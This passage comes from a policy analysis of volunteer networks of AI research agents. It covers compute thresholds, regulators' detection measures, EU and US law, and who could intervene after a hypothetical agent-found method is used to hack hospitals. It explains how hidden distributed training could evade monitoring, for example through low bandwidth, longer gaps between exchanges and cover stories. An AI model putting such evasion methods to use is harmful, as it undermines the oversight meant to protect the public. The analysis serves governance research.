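The bandwidth test is less clear. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no home connection is that fast, but the definition adds up the bandwidth between all the machines. The average US connection uploads at 57 megabits per second, so about 440 homes together would reach the limit. If the test instead counts the data the machines actually exchange, agents that share only text would stay far below the limit.

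A regulator could argue that autoresearch@home fits the remaining phrase, about performing workloads together, because it runs one large research workload. Its agents claim experiments to avoid repeating them, start from a common script and build on one another's results. The counterargument is that each GPU completes its experiment without data from any other GPU, and would do so even if the network went down. If sharing results were enough, two laboratories that read each other's papers would also form a cluster.

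MIRI presents the clause as a ban on unregistered joint training, which would not cover agents that exchange only text. If volunteers' processors counted as AI chips, the broader reading would also cover old projects such as SETI@home, whose server divided one set of recordings among its volunteers. That reading would also be awkward to enforce, because somebody would have to register a cluster whose members change from hour to hour. A network that trains one model together clearly meets the definition once its chips exceed the limit. Hyperspace's 32 nodes, mostly laptops and small virtual machines, probably did not exceed it.

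In April 2026, MIRI added a second limit to the definition: 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Older A100 chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could hold 50 of them, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, and stay within the original limit. The change forces a developer either to train a smaller model or to split it across sites. MIRI estimates that hiding a frontier-scale run would then take five times as many sites and nearly double the cost. Rahman's later paper puts the increase at about 50% for a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run.

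The memory limit would not affect a research agent, because its model has about 50 million parameters and fits easily on one GPU. Rahman's version also applies only to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards generally lack.

### What a regulator could detect

Research agents produce less traffic than machines that train a large model together. Rahman finds that a hidden training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site. A site using the full 40 megabits would transfer about 430 gigabytes a day. An agent that runs 12 experiments an hour and publishes 100 kilobytes of code, scores and notes for each would send 29 megabytes a day, about 15,000 times less.

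A small joint run can be just as hard to notice. At about one exchange every 25 minutes, each Hyperspace node would have sent less than two megabytes of updates in a day.

Timing could reveal a joint run, because its machines exchange data at the same moments. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for such patterns in the volume of data and the addresses that machines contact, but the companies would have to share the information. A developer could also make the pattern harder to detect by lengthening the gaps between exchanges. Research agents have no common schedule to detect, because each one publishes whenever its experiment ends. To an internet provider, this looks like ordinary use of a website.

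Popular research networks might make joint training easier to hide. MIRI points out that if inspectors found one site of a secret run, its operator could deny doing anything prohibited. The operator could claim to be running autoresearch, which would be hard to disprove from the outside because autoresearch and joint training both keep GPUs busy training language models.

Rahman rates six measures against a hidden joint run and recommends the last four in the table below. The final column extends the assessment to research agents, which Rahman does not discuss.

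| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Against a network of research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on internet speed** | High | Low | Little effect, because the agents exchange small files |
| **Monitoring internet traffic** | Very low | Very low | Little effect |
| **Chip registry with location checks** | High | Medium | Finds registered chips but does not show what research they do |
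| **Rewards for whistleblowers** | High | Low | Could expose a secret network; an open one already publishes its work |
| **Memory limit** | Medium | Medium | No effect, because the models are tiny |
| **Inspections at short notice** | Medium | Medium | Little effect, because each machine may be running a lawful experiment |

A server would check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Many chips already in use lack the necessary software and cannot have it added. A registry of data-centre chips would also miss volunteers' gaming cards unless governments extended it to millions of ordinary computers.

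Some proposals would build a meter into each chip to count its operations. The meter would add up a volunteer's experiments, which the laws' thresholds do not do. An H100 in constant use would pass 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about ten months. But no one could tell from the total alone whether the chip had trained 83,000 tiny models or helped to train one large one. Ansari cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

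Volunteers who rent GPUs are easier to see because cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network activity, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their activity. Even with perfect identification, a regulator would learn only that someone was training a model, which many students and small companies do every day.

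Kryś and colleagues' concern about shutting down a peer-to-peer system also applies differently to research than to training. If a government stopped a joint training run early enough, the model would not be finished. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites simultaneously, because newer training methods can continue after some sites are lost. Stopping a research network would prevent only future experiments, since anyone could already have copied its earlier findings.

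### Where compute rules still help

A training method produces a powerful model only when somebody uses it in a large run, which still takes a great many chips. Compute rules can apply to that run even if they covered none of the research behind it. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even if that power is spread across several sites. A government could track these companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share information about large customers.

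Rahman's results weaken this reply for thresholds of 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, which a developer could exceed with $2 million or $31 million of hardware, respectively. The results support the reply at the frontier, because a secret operation with thousands of sites would need many technicians, any of whom might report it, and billions of dollars in purchases that financial investigators could trace.

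Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder. It needs fewer exchanges between chips than ordinary training, so developers could spread it over smaller sites with slower connections. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Ege Erdil as saying that researchers do not yet understand this kind of training as well as ordinary training.

Networks that recruit strangers are also easy to find. autoresearch@home publishes its joining instructions, and new Hyperspace nodes connect through six fixed entry points. An official could join and read the results to learn what the agents were studying. A private group of 50 people running the same software would be much harder to find, because it would need no special building or outside technicians.

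Some critics doubt that governments should base rules on compute at all. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, points out that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold, they miss newer models that are more capable with less compute. Eighteen months after GPT-4's release, models with only eight billion parameters matched it on some important tests.

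Hyperdimensional's broader objection is that governments should start by assuming they do not control AI. Trying to control its development could drive it out of sight, much as prohibition did with the drug trade. The newsletter considered Folding@home-style training an unlikely extreme, but Pluralis-8B has since shown that such training can work on a small scale.

This objection is persuasive for volunteers' research, where control would mean watching what people do with ordinary home computers, but less so for frontier training, which still depends on a few identifiable companies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a modest use of thresholds, as a filter for identifying which models regulators should examine more closely, with a procedure for updating the thresholds.

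California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The law also states that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Lawmakers could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but one low enough to cover a five-minute experiment would also cover students' coursework.

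## Who is responsible, and who could intervene?

Compute rules do not cover a volunteer network's experiments, so a government that wanted to prevent or punish a harmful result would have to act through the people and companies involved. It would be hard to say which of them is responsible, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a security researcher writes a test that scores small language models on how many known flaws they find in old versions of open-source software. The aim is to help programmers fix such flaws. A company sets up a volunteer network, similar to autoresearch@home, to improve the score. One night a volunteer's agent, which runs on a commercial AI model, finds a training method that reaches the same score with a tenth of the computation. The agent publishes its code in the shared memory and on a code-hosting site. Two months later, criminals train their own model with the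 method and use it to break into several hospitals' computers.

The criminals have broken the law, but the police may never find them. Five other parties helped produce or spread the method without intending harm. The table shows how the main AI laws would probably apply to each.

| Party | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Author of the test** | No defined role | No duties |
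| **Company that runs the network** | Possibly the provider of its software, unless an open-source exemption applies | No duties |
| **Volunteer** | Exempt if the activity is purely personal | No duties |
| **AI company** | Provider of the agent and the model behind it | Duties that concern its own model |
| **Code host** | Not a provider; other EU law covers its liability | No duties |

### The EU AI Act

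The AI Act places most of its duties on providers. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. Publishing a training method does not make anybody a provider, because a method is neither a system nor a model.

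The small models that the agents trained do not change this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the European Commission's guidance on general-purpose models. The guidance normally applies above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and a five-minute experiment uses about 1/800,000 of that. The Act also excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the exclusion would not apply if an agent tried its flaw-finding model on live websites.

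The guidelines also exclude failed experiments, research-only runs and publicly available artificial data from a model's total, so a lab that adopts the method would not have to count the volunteers' experiments.

The agent itself falls under the EU AI Act. The European Commission says that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents, even though agents are not a separate legal category. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but a general coding agent does not qualify just because a volunteer uses it for research. The AI company therefore remains the provider. If its model poses systemic risk, the company must assess that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information, order a recall or impose a fine.

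A serious incident includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to serious harm. The hospital attack resulted indirectly from the agent's work, but the agent did not malfunction, since it did what the volunteer and the network had told it to do. The AI company also might never learn of the connection, because it would have to trace the criminals' method back to one customer's session.

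Under the EU AI Act, the volunteer counts as a deployer, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. An unpaid hobbyist is probably exempt, but someone who lends an employer's machine or earns something of value from the network might not be. Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that July's amendments moved the deadlines for these systems to 2027 and 2028.

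The company that runs the network might be a provider under the EU AI Act if it distributes an AI system to volunteers. The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under certain transparency rules. Hyperspace publishes its repository under an open-source licence, but the program its volunteers install may not be open source.

Under the guidelines, a code host does not become a model's provider when someone uploads the model to its repository. The Act leaves hosts' liability to the EU's Digital Services Act, which generally protects a host that does not know about illegal content and removes it promptly on finding out. A training method is not normally illegal, so the host would not have to take it down.

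A responsible party would be easier to identify if the volunteers had trained one large model together. Under the guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. Covenant-72B was trained with enough computation to count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines, but Pluralis-8B was not. This rule would still be difficult to apply to a peer-to-peer network with no coordinator or contracts.

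The new method could also help a legitimate company avoid becoming a provider. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Suppose the original took 10<sup>25</sup> operations and adding the flaw-finding ability used to take half as many, or 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. With the new method, it would take 5% of the original computation, well below the limit, even though the resulting model would be just as capable.

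### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both laws impose duties on a "frontier developer", a person who trains or starts to train a model above the compute threshold. In the example, only the AI company is likely to qualify.

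The company's duties would barely apply to the hospital attack. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing something on a short list, such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Here the frontier model only ran training experiments, and the criminals' much smaller model carried out the attack, so the AI company probably wouldn't have to report the attack. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

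Both laws also exclude the risk from information that a frontier model outputs if similar information is already public from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Nothing similar was public when the agent found the method. Once the code was online, the AI company could argue that its model created no risk covered by the laws when it explained the method to other customers. But it is unclear whether a web page that an agent wrote counts as a source other than a foundation model.

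The laws treat the same research differently when it happens inside an AI company. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and send summaries to a state office, normally every three months. If the company's own agents had been searching for the method, the assessment would have covered that work. The company must also assess a new model before releasing it to customers, but nobody has to assess what a volunteer network does with it afterwards.

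California law protects certain employees of frontier developers who report dangers, but a volunteer who noticed something alarming in the shared memory would not be an employee.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the hospitals no right to sue, though it leaves other legal remedies in place. It also leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible. The hospitals could try an ordinary negligence claim, but they would generally have to show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The company that runs the network looks the most exposed, because it chose a subject related to hacking and let agents publish without review. The volunteer, who was asleep, looks much less exposed. Either could argue that the criminals' decision was the real cause.

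Congress could replace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws, give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. By the end of that month, Congress was expected to pass nothing before the November elections except perhaps a measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

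Even the Senate's approach might not have helped in the example, because a power to block models does not stop anyone from publishing a method. A duty of care could matter more if the company running the network counted as an AI firm.

### Voluntary limits

Leading labs wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and these frameworks cover automated AI research. But each applies only to one company's models and staff. A lab can promise to add security or pause its own work when its agents can speed up AI research, but it cannot make that promise for a volunteer who uses a model the lab didn't make.

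An agreement among several labs on how capable their models may become would have the same limitation. It would apply only to those who joined, so it would not cover a volunteer network unless the people running it joined too.

Even then, the volunteers' own models would be far too weak to reach any limit meant for leading labs. But their discoveries could help a lab outside the agreement reach a given level of ability with less computation.

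### Project rules

The people who run a network can act before its agents find anything, because they choose what the agents research and how the results are scored. They could refuse a test of how well a model designs toxins, for example, or require volunteers to opt in to sensitive topics. A test of how well a model finds software flaws is a harder case, because the same ability helps programmers fix software and criminals attack it.

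They could also delay publication. Security researchers often tell a program's developers about a flaw before telling the public. A network could similarly hold back a sensitive method for a month while software teams used it to check their own code. But if autoresearch@home hid its best script, other agents might waste time rediscovering it, and nobody outside a small group could check the result.

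A delay also requires the volunteer's cooperation, because the agent's code is on the volunteer's machine. Hyperspace's nodes pass results on almost at once, before anyone can review them. Because autoresearch's code is public, people who dislike one network's rules can start another.

### The AI companies

The company that supplies an agent's language model can watch the research as it happens, because the agent's prompts, scripts and interpretations of results all pass through the company's servers. It can refuse a request, suspend an account or warn the people who run the network.

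An AI company may also be able to intervene by enforcing its terms of service, without deciding whether the research is dangerous. The blogger Steshenko proposed a pool in which subscribers would let strangers use their leftover quota, and conceded that this "runs against most terms of service today". AI companies do not want customers to hand their accounts to strangers, and a stranger's job could expose the subscriber's passwords. Imbue's scheme avoids part of this problem because the agent runs under the owner's account on the owner's computer. An AI company could still stop the scheme by restricting unattended use, but this would block the planned genetics research along with anything harmful.

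A rule against building competing models would be harder to apply. A model with 50 million parameters competes with nobody, but the method used to train it might help a rival. Konwinski criticised a policy under which Anthropic silently worsened its model's answers to suspected competitors. The policy is an example of how a company could use its control over a model, and a reason for caution, since a company could restrict a rival's work in the name of safety.

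The main difficulty is recognising a dangerous experiment. In the example, the agent edited a training script, as many students' agents do every day, and only the score showed that the change was important. A discovery may also combine changes from several volunteers, some using Claude and others using Codex, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sees the whole process. Their staff could read the network's public results, but by then other people could too.

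### Open-weight models

Volunteers can avoid the leading AI companies by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot see what people do with their own copies or cut off their access. Users can also train a copy further to remove its safeguards.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, but few volunteers could run one at home. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, more than six H100 GPUs have combined.

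Most volunteers would therefore have to rent access from a company that hosts the model. That company could see their prompts and refuse to serve them, but the volunteers could then use the same model through another host.

Smaller models remove even this possibility. Hyperspace's software can choose and download an open-weight model to fit the volunteer's graphics card, from one billion parameters for a card with 4 gigabytes of memory to 32 billion for one with 80. An agent that relies only on such a model needs no outside AI company, but it will be a weaker researcher. If the leading companies refused to help with a dangerous subject, they would probably slow a determined network by some months, which could be enough time for software teams to repair the most serious flaws.

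### The network's own servers

Ensue can see every experiment that agents claim in autoresearch@home, along with the scores and scripts they publish. It can delete a result, expel a volunteer, restore an earlier baseline or change the instructions that new agents read. In a network with a central server, these controls are the most direct way to stop a harmful result from spreading.

Before anyone can intervene, somebody has to notice the result. Reading 2,300 experiments at two minutes each would take 77 hours, nearly as long as the four days the agents took to run them. If only 30 set a record, reading those would take an hour. A reviewer could therefore check each record before other agents adopted it as their new baseline, though this would cause some delay. This review would have caught the method in the example, but not a dangerous technique that scored poorly on the network's test.

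Hyperspace has no server that approves results. Its six entry points reveal which machines are joining, but research does not have to pass through them. Two are in the United States, and the others are in Europe, Asia, South America and Oceania, so no single government could order all of them to close. Closing them would keep most new nodes out, but existing nodes could keep exchanging results, and anyone could advertise a new entry point.

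The program that volunteers install is a stronger control. The company behind Hyperspace could use one of its frequent updates to block a subject or turn off research altogether. Volunteers could refuse the update, but many would probably install it without reading what had changed.

### Code hosts

A code host such as GitHub can see what agents publish in public repositories and which accounts they use, and it can delete the files or close the accounts. Hyperspace keeps its whole archive in one repository, so GitHub could take down the archive by removing that repository. If GitHub deleted the code behind autoresearch@home's results, the links from the results to the code would stop working.

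This would make a method harder to find but might not make it unavailable. Git, the system these repositories use, normally gives everyone who downloads a repository its full history. By April 2026, users had made 155 copies of Hyperspace's repository on GitHub alone. GitHub could delete those, but not the copies on people's own computers. Hyperspace results also reach the archive last, so other nodes would already have them.

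### GPU rental firms

Rental firms know which chips a customer uses and for how long, but they do not normally read the customer's code. Ansari describes proposals for these firms to verify each customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the chips. In one version, the firm would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold.

A volunteer would never trigger such a warning, because someone who rents a single H100 would need 80 years to reach one per cent of California's threshold. A firm could close the volunteer's account for another reason, but the network would lose only one machine. The firm has no control over volunteers who own their GPUs.

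Rental firms have a better chance of stopping the criminals, who need to train a model large enough to be useful. But the new method has already cut the computation they need by 90%, and they can split the rest among several firms. Ansari thinks identity checks are straightforward for one firm but much harder to coordinate across many.

### The case against intervention

Open networks have a safety advantage over private research. Anyone can read what agents in autoresearch@home have tried, whereas outsiders rarely see a lab's failed experiments or unpublished methods. In the example, publication gave software teams and criminals the same cheap way to find flaws. If the criminals had discovered the method themselves, nobody else would have known to prepare. This argument is strongest where defenders can act quickly, and weaker in biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer to produce than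 a software patch.

Large companies also hold many of the possible controls. If governments asked them to decide which volunteers' research was acceptable, this would strengthen the firms whose power open networks are supposed to limit. Kryś and colleagues, writing about decentralised training, suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. Research that anyone can use could do the same, but only if the networks produce something that matters.

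Governments do not license ordinary AI research either, so university groups and companies publish training methods without permission, including some that make dangerous models cheaper. Before the AI Act passed, an open letter on EleutherAI's website asked lawmakers to clarify that collaborating on open-source AI in public repositories would not subject developers to the Act's requirements. It would be odd to regulate a volunteer's five-minute experiment more strictly than a large lab's paper.

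Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do. If a university would have published the same method two months later, the network gave criminals a two-month head start. If nobody else was working on the problem, the network added much more risk. Regulators would have to estimate the marginal risk before acting, often with little evidence.

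In most open research, a scientist who finds a dangerous method usually understands it and can decide not to publish. According to the AI Act's recital on research, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, all research and development should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. An agent on a volunteer network can publish its code before any person has read it, so nobody has had the chance to apply those standards. A network could require a person to approve new records in sensitive fields such as hacking and biology before publication, and let agents in other fields go on publishing at once.
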